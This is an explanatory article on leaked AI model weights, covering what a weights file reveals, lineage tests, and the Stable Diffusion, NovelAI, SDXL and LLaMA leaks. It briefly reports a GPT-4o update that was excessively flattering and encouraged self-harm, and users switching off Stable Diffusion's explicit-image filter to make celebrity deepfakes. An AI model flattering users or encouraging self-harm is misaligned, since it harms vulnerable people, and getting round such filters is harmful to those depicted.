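# Leaked weights of unreleased AI models, from Meta's LLaMA to Mistral's Miqu

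## What a file of model weights can and cannot reveal

The weights, or parameters, of an AI model are the numbers set during its training. Some developers publish them, so anyone can run, study and alter the model. Others keep them on their own servers and sell only the model's answers. Since 2022, the weights of several models have leaked, either before a planned release or when the developer had planned none. The best-known cases are LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta whose weights appeared on a file-sharing network in March 2023, and "miqu-1-70b", a model from the French company Mistral that appeared on a public website in January 2024. People downloaded these files to use the models and to find out how they were built, though how much they could learn depended on what the files contained.

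### Weights, code and paid access

A language model works by arithmetic on lists of numbers. Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies them by large tables of numbers called matrices. Finally, the model scores every token in its vocabulary for how likely it is to come next. The numbers in the matrices are the weights. They start out random, and training adjusts them in small steps until the scores predict real text well. A model trained only in this way is a base model. Developers usually then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, for instance to make it follow instructions. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point during training.

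The code that carries out the multiplications is small and separate from the weights. It follows the model's architecture, meaning the number of layers, their widths and how they connect. Many developers use nearly the same architecture, so a program for one model will often run another after a change of settings. Weights are therefore useful even without the developer's code. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, lists only two things that a thief would still need after taking the weights: the computing power to run the model, and the architecture, which the thief might infer from the structure of the weights. The developer has already paid for training, the expensive part; RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.

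Most people use a model without holding its weights, through a website or paid interface that sends their text to the developer's servers and returns an answer. The developer can watch for misuse, close an account or replace the model overnight. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from OpenAI. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI also released the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded more than three million times a month. It cannot undo that release in the same way, because it can stop offering the file but cannot reach the copies that others already hold.

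Each copy of a leaked weights file works as well as the original and runs without any contact with the developer. A takedown notice, a demand under US copyright law that a website remove infringing material, may get the file removed from one site, but it doesn't affect copies on private disks.

### What the file shows directly

A weights file lists named matrices, each with its dimensions and number format, followed by the numbers themselves. The names usually indicate each matrix's role. The file usually comes with the vocabulary, since the model is useless without it, and a short configuration file.

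Hugging Face's *Platypus2-70B / config.json* is a typical configuration file, from a fine-tune of Llama 2 70B, the largest model in the family that Meta released openly in July 2023. It gives 80 layers, a width of 8,192, an inner width of 28,672, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a maximum text length of 4,096 tokens. Some of these values can also be read from the shapes of the weight matrices, but the maximum length does not affect the shape of any matrix in this architecture. Similarly, a matrix 8,192 wide has the same shape whether the model divides it into 64 parts or 32. Without the configuration file, an outsider has to guess such settings and see which of them produce sensible text. The file also lists Llama 2 70B as the source of the weights, but anyone can edit that line.

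The shapes of the weight matrices are enough to work out how large the model is. Each layer of Llama 2 70B has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part computes a query for each token and compares it with a key for each earlier token; the better the match, the more of that earlier token's value it mixes in. It does this in 64 parallel heads, each 128 numbers wide, for a total width of 8,192. The keys and values have only 8 heads, each shared by eight query heads, so their matrices are 8 × 128 = 1,024 wide. The feed-forward part uses three matrices to expand each token's list from 8,192 numbers to 28,672 and shrink it again.

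| Part of one layer | Shape | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Query matrix | 8,192 × 8,192 | 67,108,864 |
| Key matrix | 8,192 × 1,024 | 8,388,608 |
| Value matrix | 8,192 × 1,024 | 8,388,608 |
| Attention output matrix | 8,192 × 8,192 | 67,108,864 |
| Three feed-forward matrices | 8,192 × 28,672 each | 704,643,072 |
| Two lists of scaling factors | 8,192 each | 16,384 |
| **Whole layer** | | **855,654,400** |

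Eighty such layers hold 68,452,352,000 weights. Two more matrices, one that turns tokens into lists of numbers and one that turns the final lists into scores, are each 32,000 × 8,192, and together they add 524,288,000. A final list of 8,192 scaling factors brings the total to 68,976,648,192, or about 69 billion, which Meta rounds up to 70 billion. If every query head had its own key and value, the total would be about 78 billion.

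### Quantization

The file's size depends on how many bits each weight uses. Llama 2 70B at 16 bits per weight needs about 138 GB, more than any consumer graphics card can hold. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits. A common method divides them into small blocks, keeps one scale for each block, and records every weight as a small whole number of steps on that scale. If the step is 0.002, the file stores a weight of 0.0137 as 7, which stands for 0.014, and the difference is permanently lost. Five bits allow 32 such numbers. The scales also take up space, and some matrices usually keep more bits, so a "five-bit" file can average about 5.7 bits per weight. For 69 billion weights, that makes about 49 GB.

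Dequantization converts the small whole numbers back into a 16-bit format, which some software requires. The file returns to its original size, but the lost precision is not recovered, so the weight in the example stays at 0.014. Miqu leaked in quantized form, and a Hugging Face user converted the five-bit version to 16 bits and gave both versions the same prompt. The outputs matched "roughly (but not entirely)", the user wrote. The first 22 words are identical, and then the outputs diverge, presumably because the two programs round differently at each step and one changed word alters everything after it. Anyone comparing a dequantized file with another model's weights has to allow for the precision lost in quantization, since small differences may come from the storage format and not from training.

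### What only a comparison shows

Two models with the same tensor shapes may have nothing else in common, because developers copy each other's architectures. Only a comparison of the two models' weight values can show lineage, meaning whether one model's weights descend from the other's.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) covers 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, of which twelve were fine-tunes of Llama 2 and nine came from separate training runs. The units in a feed-forward part of a neural network (28,672 in each layer of the 70B model) can be reordered without changing the output, provided that the rows and columns of the matrices move together. The units' original order depends on the random numbers used at the start of training. Similar units in two separately trained models therefore share a position only by chance, whereas fine-tuning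 leaves each unit where it was. The tests pair the units of two models by similarity and check whether the paired units are in the same positions. They identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs of models, although one of the fine-tunes had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens after Llama 2. The tests also link miqu to Llama 2 70B.

Later methods cover more kinds of change. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) could still recognise a model's descendants after someone had quantized them or cut parts out. It could also tell them from distilled models, which learn by imitating another model's answers and share none of its weights. A negative result therefore leaves open whether the developer trained its model on a competitor's output. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared more than 110 pairs of models and also detected finer differences,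 such as how much data two models with the same base had been trained on. Such tests are useful even without leaks, since over 60 per cent of the models on Hugging Face document no parent, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026).

These comparisons require a candidate parent model. If a leaked model descends from one that its developer never published, outsiders have nothing to compare it with. A match alone also doesn't show which model came first, or whether both descend from a third; to establish that, people need dates, documents or an admission from the developer. An owner who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle its units, which defeats the simpler tests. Zhu and colleagues have a second test that withstands shuffling, but it doesn't give an exact probability of error.

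### What the file does not show

No known method can recover a list of a model's training texts from its weights file. Some methods recover partial information about those texts, but each gives much less than a list.

Memorised text is the most direct evidence of what a model was trained on. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B, a later Meta model, reproduced *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost word for word when they gave it the book's first few words. This kind of test can confirm that a book was in the training data but cannot rule one out, and the tester must already have a copy of the book.

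The vocabulary is another source of information about training data. Developers usually build it by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of symbols in a body of text, so the order of the merges reflects how frequent the pairs were. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses that order to estimate that 39 per cent of the text used to build GPT-4o's vocabulary was in languages other than English. However, the model itself may have been trained on different text. Llama 2, for example, kept the vocabulary of the first LLaMA although Meta had changed the mix of training data, so the vocabulary could not have shown the change.

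The weights also hold traces of how often each token appeared in training. Each token has its own row in the first matrix, and training moves that row away from its starting size. In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) measured the rows for the 256 single-byte tokens in Qwen3.8-27B, a Chinese model with public weights and an undisclosed amount of training data. Thirteen of these bytes can never occur in validly encoded text, and exactly those thirteen rows were still at their starting size. For the bytes that do occur, the frequencies estimated from row size were within a factor of four of an estimate from public text. Zhang and colleagues consider the method accurate to an order of magnitude, and it has to be recalibrated for each model.

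Researchers can learn more from weights about fine-tuning data, provided the base model is also available. The difference between the two sets of weights shows the direction in which fine-tuning pushed the model, so researchers can search for texts that would push it the same way. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) did this for a model that sorts news articles by topic. A new model trained on the selected texts reached 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 65 per cent for random texts and 88 per cent for the real data. The selected texts were therefore a workable substitute for the real data. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimated the proportions of different categories in fine-tuning data, but only for BERT and GPT-2, two small models from 2018 and 2019, and with the categories known beforehand. I don't expect either result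 to carry over to the trillions of tokens used to train a large base model.

The amount of computing used to train a model is just as hard to determine from the file. A common rule of thumb puts it at six operations per weight per training token, and the file supplies only the number of weights. The smallest models of the first and second Llama families have matrices of the same shapes, yet *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta trained the first on 1 trillion tokens and the second on 2 trillion. For Llama 2 70B, the paper gives 2 trillion tokens and 1,720,320 hours of graphics processor time. With 69 billion weights, the rule of thumb gives about 8 × 10²³ operations, which nobody could have calculated without the token count.

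The file also doesn't include the reasons for a design. Anyone can see from the shapes that Llama 2 70B has 8 key-value heads for 64 query heads. Touvron and colleagues explain that a model writing text keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, and that this store becomes a bottleneck for long texts. Meta therefore trained three versions of a 30-billion-weight model on 150 billion tokens each: one with a full set of key-value heads, one with 8, and one with a single head. The version with 8 did about as well as the full set on most tasks and better on average than the version with one. It also suited Meta's servers, which spread a large model over eight processors. To keep the versions similar in size, Meta widened the feed-forward parts of the 8-head version by a factor of 1.3, which probably explains the unusually large inner width of 28,672 in the released model. An outsider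 might have guessed some of this, but the final file contains no record of the failed and rejected versions.

### How weights get out

How weights leak affects what comes with them. In a breach, an intruder copies files from the developer's systems and may take code and internal documents along with the weights. NovelAI, a company that sells AI-written stories and images, was breached in 2022. With gated access, the developer gives weights only to approved applicants under a restrictive licence, and one of them may pass the files on. LLaMA leaked after Meta had begun sharing it with researchers this way. A business customer may also hold a copy to run on its own machines, and Mistral said miqu came from such a customer. That kind of copy may be quantized, and the developer may have added a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies the source.

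Other weights leak when a release is already under way and someone uploads them too early. This is the usual explanation for the copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B that circulated shortly before its launch in July 2024. Such weights may be complete and at full precision, and the developer's documentation soon follows. A model that runs on users' phones or computers must be stored on those devices in some form, and people have extracted Google's Gemini Nano from software on them. Google had already delivered that file to users, in a format meant for its own programs.

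## Image models: Stable Diffusion and NovelAI, 2022 and 2023

The leaks of 2022 involved text-to-image models, which turn a written description, or prompt, into a picture. The London company Stability AI released the best-known model, Stable Diffusion, in August 2022 with the American company Runway and a research group at LMU Munich. The model has three parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers. A second network, the U-Net, starts from random noise and removes some of it in each of about 50 steps. A decoder then expands the result into a full-size picture. To train the U-Net, the developers add noise to captioned pictures and adjust the weights until it can predict the added noise.

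The prompt steers every step through cross-attention, which works like the attention in a language model except that each position in the picture supplies a query and the tokens of the prompt supply the keys and values. The program also runs the U-Net twice per step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference. If c is the noise estimate with the prompt and u is the estimate without it, the program uses u + s(c − u), where the guidance scale s is 7.5 by default. According to 80 Level's *Developers of Stable Diffusion Release the AI's Code*, the U-Net has 860 million weights and the text encoder 123 million. Together they have about a seventieth as many weights as Llama 2 70B, so anyone with a copy could run the model on a good home graphics card.

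### The research checkpoint of August 2022

Stability released Stable Diffusion in stages. More than 10,000 people were already testing the model on the company's servers when Stability began giving the weights to approved researchers on 10 August 2022. ActuIA, a French trade publication, put the number of researchers at about 1,000. In its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, Stability AI promised a public release "soon". The terms allowed only research use and forbade recipients from sharing the weights without the authors' consent. Esser (2022), in *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License*, replaced those terms with an open licence dated 22 August. Patrick Esser of Runway had led the work on the model with Robin Rombach of LMU Munich.

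By then someone had already passed the weights on. Emad Mostaque, Stability's chief executive, confirmed this while answering users' questions that October, saying that the weights "when we released it for academia, were leaked" (imaginAIry, *Q&A with Emad Mostaque*). His remark suggests that one of the approved researchers leaked them, but it doesn't identify anyone.

The exact day of the leak is less certain. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, puts it 12 days after Stability first offered the model on its own servers. The AI Incident Database's entry, *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn*, is dated 17 August. Twelve days after the 10 August announcement is 22 August, the day of the public release, so the two dates agree only if Solaiman counts from the earlier testing. Users of the forum 4chan made pornographic pictures of celebrities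 with the leaked copy. Stability's software had a filter against explicit pictures, but as ActuIA noted, users could switch it off.

The leak taught outsiders almost nothing about how the model was built, because the developers had already published the code and a description of the training. The researchers could choose between three checkpoints. The first was trained for 237,000 steps on small pictures and 194,000 on larger ones. The second continued from the first for 515,000 steps on pictures that a program had rated as attractive, and the third continued from the second for another 195,000. The leaked file was presumably one of these. On 22 August the developers added a fourth, which also continued from the second but for 225,000 steps. Within days of the leak, the public could therefore legally download a slightly better version than the leaked one.

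Stability still released the model as planned. Solaiman, who worked at Hugging Face, concluded that developers who release a model in stages need to guard against leaks between the stages. Solaiman argued that restricting who may download a file is unreliable because researchers share things within their own circles and the developer cannot watch them all, though the restriction is still an obstacle.

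### The NovelAI breach

NovelAI is a subscription service from the American company Anlatan. It launched in June 2021 as an AI story generator and added image generation on 3 October 2022, using a version of Stable Diffusion that Anlatan had fine-tuned on anime-style images. Subscribers paid $10 to $25 a month. *The Impact of Generative AI on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) reports that intruders attacked NovelAI's server on 6 October and released the model and its training code. The files spread as a torrent, in which downloaders also send pieces to each other, so no single website holds the only copy.

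The copied material included the fine-tuned model, the training code, part of the software that ran the service, and several small add-on networks that NovelAI called hypernetworks. This was more informative than a leak of weights alone, because three of NovelAI's four main changes to Stable Diffusion concerned how it trained or ran the model, which the shapes of the weight matrices do not show. Someone with the code could see what the engineers had done, but would still have had to guess why.

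NovelAI explained its technical choices on 11 October, five days after the breach, in a post called *NovelAI Improvements on Stable Diffusion*. The engineers described what they had tried over three months and why they had rejected some alternatives, but did not mention the breach. Mostaque said NovelAI had been about to publish its improvements anyway, probably the following week. If so, the intruders brought the disclosure forward by only a few days, although he was speaking about another company's plans.

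### What NovelAI changed

The first change was to the text encoder. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The encoder has 12 layers, and Stable Diffusion uses the output of the last. NovelAI used the output of the eleventh and then applied the normalisation that usually follows the twelfth. CLIP condenses each caption into a single list of numbers to match it with pictures, and NovelAI's engineers wrote that the values change abruptly in the last layer to prepare for this. They credited the idea to Google's Imagen model and to discussions among members of EleutherAI, an open research group.

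The unmodified Stable Diffusion could already work with the eleventh layer's output, though slightly less accurately, so NovelAI fine-tuned the model to use it. One test prompt was "Hatsune Miku, Red Dress", after a virtual singer with turquoise hair. Early in training, the red tended to spread from the dress into the singer's hair and eyes, especially when the model used the last layer. NovelAI showed no measurements, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The two layers produce lists of the same length, so a program that runs the leaked copy with the wrong layer makes worse pictures without giving an error message.

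NovelAI's second change let the model train on pictures of different proportions. Training programs process pictures in batches, and all the pictures in a batch must have the same size. Programs usually cut a square out of the middle of every picture, which often removed people's heads and feet. It also made some captions wrong, because a picture labelled "crown" might no longer contain one. Cutting the square at a random place helped only slightly. The engineers also considered padding each picture to a common size, but that would have wasted computing power on empty borders.

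They instead sorted the pictures by proportion into buckets. Each bucket had a fixed size of at most 393,216 pixels (512 × 768), with no side longer than 1,024. To generate the list of buckets, the program increased the width from 256 in steps of 64 and used the greatest height within both limits each time. A width of 384 allowed a height of 1,024, and a width of 512 allowed 768. The program then repeated this with width and height swapped, removed duplicates and added a 512 × 512 bucket.

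A photograph of 1,000 × 1,400 pixels, for example, goes into the 512 × 768 bucket. Scaled to a height of 768, it is 549 pixels wide, and the program trims the extra 37 columns. Cropping the original to a square would have removed 400 of its 1,400 rows. NovelAI reported that the trimming usually removed less than 32 pixels. For every batch, the program chose one bucket at random, with the odds proportional to the number of images in each bucket. Otherwise it would have used up the buckets with few images early and finished training on only the most common proportions.

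The third change tripled the maximum prompt length. CLIP processes at most 77 tokens at a time, two of which mark the beginning and end, so Stable Diffusion ignored everything after the 75th token of a prompt. NovelAI's users wrote long lists of descriptive tags and quickly reached that limit. The new code padded each prompt with end markers to a multiple of 75 tokens, up to a maximum of 225, then split it into pieces of 75, ran each piece through CLIP separately and joined the results.

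The U-Net didn't need larger matrices to handle longer prompts, because cross-attention can compare a query with any number of keys. The empty prompt had to be padded to the same length. CLIP encodes each piece of the prompt separately, so a word in one piece cannot affect how CLIP encodes a word in another, and only the U-Net combines the pieces. Stable Diffusion could already make some use of these longer inputs, and NovelAI varied the length of the prompts during fine-tuning to adapt the model to them.

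The hypernetworks were the most original of the four changes and the only one with its own weights files. NovelAI used the word for a small extra network that alters the numbers passing through a larger one without changing the larger one's weights. Other researchers had used it in 2016 for a network that generates another network's weights. Anlatan began work on its version in 2021 for its story-writing models. When its engineers received Stable Diffusion for research before the public release, they first tried to teach the model a new style or subject by training only an additional input, a method close to textual inversion, but found that the input could hold too little information.

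They then applied small networks to the keys and values in the U-Net's cross-attention layers and left everything else unchanged. Altering the keys changes which parts of the picture respond to a word, and altering the values changes what the word contributes there. The shallow attention layers quickly began to memorise the training pictures, so the engineers penalised them during training. They wrote, again without publishing figures, that the result was as good as fine-tuning the whole model or better in some cases, particularly with few training pictures, because the original model stayed intact. The leaked files let users load the hypernetworks NovelAI had already trained and, with suitable software, make their own.

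### The Asuka test

People who had downloaded the files reproduced a known picture to check that their copy was complete and set up correctly. The starting noise comes from a random number generator, which produces the same noise whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. If the weights, prompt, seed, number of steps and other settings all match, the picture should match too.

On 8 October an anonymous forum user posted a NovelAI prompt for Asuka Langley, a character from the anime *Neon Genesis Evangelion*, sitting cross-legged on a chair. An anonymous guide, *NovelAI Tutorial*, told readers to change the setting for the text encoder's last layers and then run this prompt as the final step of installation. Readers could then compare their image with the one from NovelAI's paid service.

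Even with the right file, any setting could make a picture differ from NovelAI's. Some sampling methods, for instance, add a little new noise at every step, and the program has to choose a seed for that noise too. According to novelai.dev's *新闻* ("News"), a page in a Chinese community guide, a popular program for running Stable Diffusion added an option on 11 October to shift this second seed, and one value brought its pictures close to NovelAI's.

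A close match was good evidence that the copy behaved like the paid service, because a substantially different model would have produced a different picture from the same noise. Small differences mattered little because graphics cards round numbers differently, and the effects of rounding usually stay small in a picture, unlike in a text. The test could not show what pictures NovelAI had trained on or which earlier models it had used.

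By 9 November, according to the Chinese guide, users had also figured out what two of NovelAI's buttons did. "Variation" sent a finished picture back through the model at a fixed strength of 0.8 and increased the seed by one for each new version. "Enhance" enlarged the picture by up to 1.5 times with an ordinary scaling method, then ran 50 steps on it at a strength between 0.2 and 0.6. Both buttons ran a standard Stable Diffusion feature with specific settings.

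### The dispute over AUTOMATIC1111's code

Stable Diffusion Web UI, a popular free interface, was written by a developer who uses the name AUTOMATIC1111. Soon after the breach, AUTOMATIC1111 added support for hypernetworks, which let users run NovelAI's complete leaked system in the program. The administrators of Stability's Discord server asked AUTOMATIC1111 to remove the feature, saying that one of NovelAI's main developers believed the code must have come from the leaked source.

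According to novelai.dev, AUTOMATIC1111 refused, replying that the code was original and built on older public research, and that hypernetworks were not unique to the leaked model. AUTOMATIC1111 also pointed out that the disputed function had appeared publicly on 21 December 2021, and accused NovelAI of copying code from the interface. The administrators then banned AUTOMATIC1111 from the server.

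Mostaque took responsibility for the ban, citing private messages that Stability did not publish and a policy against supporting stolen code. In the same answer, Mostaque conceded part of the counter-accusation, saying that NovelAI had acknowledged copying code released under the AGPL, an open-source licence with strict conditions on reuse, and had removed it and apologised. The answer, as imaginAIry recorded it, is not entirely consistent, because Mostaque had just said that AUTOMATIC1111's interface was not open source. Either that statement was wrong or the copied code came from somewhere else.

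AUTOMATIC1111's date for the older function supports the claim that the basic method was public before the breach, but it does not rule out that AUTOMATIC1111 looked at NovelAI's code when making the interface work with NovelAI's files. Some similarity was unavoidable, because a program that loads a weights file has to use the names and shapes in that file, and anyone who had the file could read them without seeing NovelAI's code. From 11 October, developers could also follow the description in NovelAI's own post, and AUTOMATIC1111's interface gained the ability to train new hypernetworks the same day. The accusation of copying therefore mainly concerns the five days between the breach and the post.

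### How far the model spread

Zhang and colleagues used the breach to study how cheap image generation affects a market for commissioned art. They write that before October 2022, China had no domestic image-generation service, and language, payment and policy barriers kept most people there from using foreign ones. The leaked model and instructions for it then spread quickly on Chinese social media. Because the model drew only anime-style pictures, they could compare orders for paintings of anime characters with orders for wallpapers, using 197,068 records from a leading Chinese art commission platform from January 2022 to February 2023. Their estimate is the change in the anime market minus the change in the wallpaper market, which removes effects common to both, such as the start of a school term.

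The paper reports that the average price fell by 64 per cent, while the number of orders rose by 121 per cent and revenue by 56 per cent. These cannot all be ordinary percentages, because such changes in price and orders would reduce revenue by about 20 per cent. The paper probably reports changes in logarithms as percentages, since those changes add up, and −64 plus 121 is 57, close to the reported 56. Converted to ordinary percentages, the figures would mean that the price fell by about 47 per cent, orders more than tripled, and revenue rose by 75 per cent.

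Private customers placed most of the additional orders, and artists who had registered before the leak received 97 per cent of the orders after it. The estimate covers the months up to February 2023, so it includes the effects of both the leaked file and the other anime models that volunteers released that autumn and winter.

### Anlatan's takedown notices

Anlatan tried to have copies and links removed from websites. On 12 November 2022 it sent Google two notices about notebooks on Google Colab, a service that lets people run code on Google's computers. It said the notebooks' owners were using them to distribute leaked NovelAI checkpoints. At the end of the month, Anlatan (2022) sent a notice asking GitHub, a site for sharing code, to remove a user's project that linked to the leaked software and contained a copy of "hydra", part of NovelAI's server code. Anlatan wrote that this was the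 second time it had found that user distributing its model and code, and it listed 23 copies of the project that other users had made.

GitHub gave some or all of the projects' owners a chance to make changes before it disabled anything. Anlatan's complaint about "hydra" alleged copying of source code, so it did not depend on whether copyright protects weights, an issue that arose with Meta's notices in 2023. By 19 October 2022, before these notices, novelai.dev was already reporting that download links for various models were failing and asking readers to help keep copies available.

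### Models said to descend from the leak

Volunteers soon published many anime models of their own, and users suspected that some contained NovelAI's weights. The volunteers could have fine-tuned NovelAI's model further or merged it with another model by averaging the two sets of weights. Merging works well when both models descend from the same parent, as all of these descended from Stable Diffusion, because matching units keep the same positions in their layers.

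Anything V3, a popular model of late 2022, was suspected most often, but the public evidence is weak. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *anything-v3.0 DMCA*, one user accused the model's publisher of copyright infringement, reproduced Anlatan's two notices to Google and linked to what the user called the publisher's confession. Other users dismissed the posts as spam. The notices, as reproduced there, concern Colab notebooks that distributed NovelAI's own checkpoints and don't mention Anything V3.

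Similar pictures would not prove descent either, since two models trained on the same kind of anime art will produce similar pictures anyway. Showing that Anything V3 works best with CLIP's second-to-last layer would not help, because other developers could copy that choice from NovelAI's post. Comparing weights would be more informative, but the comparison would have to show more than that the two models are related, since both descend from Stable Diffusion. One could subtract Stable Diffusion's weights from both models and check whether the remaining changes point in the same direction, using models that volunteers had trained separately on similar pictures as a control. The accuser in the discussion offered no such evidence. Anything V3 plausibly contains weights from NovelAI, but the discussion does not establish that it does.

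Anlatan eventually released the weights of an old anime model, NovelAI's Anime V2, for research and personal use. It described the model as "old, more capable" and based on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The download contains only the U-Net and the image encoder and decoder. The company told users to take the missing parts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and, as in 2022, to use CLIP's second-to-last layer. The leaked model was version 1, according to *NovelAI Diffusion V3*, an unofficial guide to a later version. The release of V2 therefore doesn't show that Anlatan ever published the model that the intruders took.

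### Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL 0.9

Two weeks after the NovelAI breach, Stability accused one of its partners, Runway, of leaking Stable Diffusion 1.5. Runway had published the model on Hugging Face, and Stability asked the site to remove it. In a public discussion titled *Legal issue(s)*, julien-c announced the request on behalf of Hugging Face and wrote that Stability was "characterizing it as a leak of their IP". Hugging Face marked the model as disputed, said it did not know what agreements existed between the two companies, and invited both to reply in public.

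Runway's chief executive replied that the new version continued research that Esser of Runway and Rombach of LMU Munich had already published, and that the licence was open. Runway therefore saw no breach of Stability's rights, and it thanked Stability for a "compute donation". Stability's lawyers then withdrew the request, and Hugging Face closed the discussion. Stability gave no public explanation in the discussion.

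Stability had wanted to wait before releasing version 1.5. Earlier that month, Mostaque had told users that it was only a small improvement on 1.4, that the developers wanted more time to consider dangerous uses, and that lawyers were working on transferring the project from the university group to Stability. US Representative Anna Eshoo had also called for restrictions on the technology. But Mostaque had said in the same session that the developers' contracts allowed them to release any model they worked on, and that "legally, we can't stop them". He was talking about Stability's own researchers, and the remark may not have covered Runway, but it weakens the claim that a release by one of the model's developers was theft.

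The record supports Runway's description better than Stability's original one. Stability's August announcement named Esser and Rombach as leaders of the work, and the licence of 22 August listed them as copyright holders. Some commenters claimed that Runway had promised to wait, but they produced no agreement. Runway seems to have deliberately released version 1.5 while its partner Stability was still hesitating, which is quite different from an intruder copying files or a researcher breaking the terms of access.

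One commenter went further and argued that nobody could steal NovelAI's models either, because they derived from Stable Diffusion and its licence gave everyone the right to share derivatives. The licence does not support this. The text that Esser published lets people who modify the model apply "additional or different license terms" to their modifications, provided they keep the restrictions on harmful uses, and does not require them to publish a modified model. Anlatan could therefore build on Stable Diffusion and keep its own version private.

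Stability used a staged release again in the summer of 2023 for SDXL, a larger successor. It first offered the version 0.9 weights under a research-only licence, and copies reportedly spread beyond the approved users before Stability released version 1.0 openly on 26 July. As in August 2022, the leak mainly gave people earlier access to a model they could soon download legally.

The design of SDXL was also public, since Stability published it that same month. SDXL uses two text encoders and, like NovelAI's model, takes the output of the second-to-last layer of each. Its U-Net applies most of its attention at reduced resolution, with no attention blocks at the highest level, two at the next and ten at the one below. It omits the lowest level of the original Stable Diffusion's U-Net.

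Anlatan built its third image model on SDXL and launched it on 15 November 2023, after about 75,000 hours of training on Nvidia's H100 processors. The company still grouped its training pictures by aspect ratio. It has since stopped relying on Stability's models. NovelAI's *Image Generation Models* describes the current version, V5, as an entirely original model that took 268,000 hours to train on the newer B200 processors. The files from 2022 are therefore several generations behind the service.

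## The LLaMA torrent of March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. Like Stability AI the summer before, it gave the weights only to approved researchers at first, but it did not promise a later public release. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) offered four sizes of language model under a noncommercial licence to academics, industry laboratories, and people in government and civil society, and Meta would decide on applications case by case. It published the paper and the code for running the models immediately, so outsiders already knew how Meta had built LLaMA when the weights leaked a week later.

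### What Meta had already published

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes models designed to be cheap to run. Under an earlier rule for getting the best model from a fixed training budget, a model with 10 billion weights should be trained on about 200 billion tokens of text. The rule doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards, and a smaller model costs less for each answer. Meta therefore trained its smallest model on 1 trillion tokens, and the model was still improving when training ended.

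| Model | Weights | Layers | Width | Heads | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 6.7 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 1.0 trillion |
| 13B | 13.0 billion | 40 | 5,120 | 40 | 1.0 trillion |
| 33B | 32.5 billion | 60 | 6,656 | 52 | 1.4 trillion |
| 65B | 65.2 billion | 80 | 8,192 | 64 | 1.4 trillion |

The architecture is close to Llama 2 70B's, except that every query head has its own keys and values. The paper lists three differences from the original transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all language models. LLaMA rescales the numbers that enter each part of a layer instead of those that leave it, which makes training more stable. Its feed-forward part uses the SwiGLU function. It represents word order by rotating the queries and keys by angles that depend on a token's position, whereas the original design added a list of numbers for each position.

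The paper also describes the training data, which nobody could have reconstructed from the weights. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplied 67 per cent of the text, and C4, a cleaned-up version of the same archive, supplied 15 per cent. GitHub code, Wikipedia in 20 languages, and books supplied 4.5 per cent each, scientific papers 2.5 per cent, and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange 2 per cent. Meta's engineers removed duplicates and non-English pages from the Common Crawl text. They also trained a small classifier to recognise pages like those Wikipedia cites as references, and discarded the rest. Training used most of the text only once, but Wikipedia and the books about twice.

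LLaMA 13B beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on five of the seven multiple-choice tests of common sense for which the paper has both scores. The 65B model was competitive with Chinchilla and PaLM, two larger unreleased models from DeepMind and Google, but scored a few points lower on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Touvron and colleagues suggest that the MMLU gap arose because their training data included only 177 GB of books and papers, while their competitors used up to 2 TB of books.

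A reader soon found a mistake in the paper. The text says LLaMA 65B beats Chinchilla on every common-sense test except BoolQ, but the table shows it ahead on BoolQ too, by 85.3 to 83.7. Readers could check the paper for consistency without the weights, but they needed the weights to check the scores themselves.

### From 4chan to Meta's own repository

Applicants waited several days for an answer. Many wrote on the GitHub page where Meta had published its code, and *llama issues 3* archives their messages. On 1 March one applicant asked whether Meta had approved anyone yet. At 04:21 UTC on 2 March another reported being approved but unable to download the weights. They were on 4chan about twelve hours later.

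In early March 2023, a user called llamanon shared a torrent of LLaMA in a running thread about chatbots on 4chan's technology board. Sources disagree about the date. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* puts the post at about 9:45 p.m. Indian time (16:15 UTC) on Thursday 2 March. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* gives 3 March, and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* gives Friday, which was the 3rd.

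The Thursday date is correct. At 23:05 UTC on 2 March, someone opened a pull request (a proposal to change a project's files) on Meta's repository, titled "Save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently". It proposed adding the torrent link next to Meta's access request form, so the torrent must have existed by then. It was already 3 March in most of Europe and Asia, which may explain the later date.

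The torrent was slow at first. On the evening of 3 March, one user complained that nobody was sharing a complete copy. The next morning, another user had been stuck at the first step for half an hour. That afternoon, someone opened another pull request, this time for a copy on Hugging Face, because the torrent was "extremely slow".

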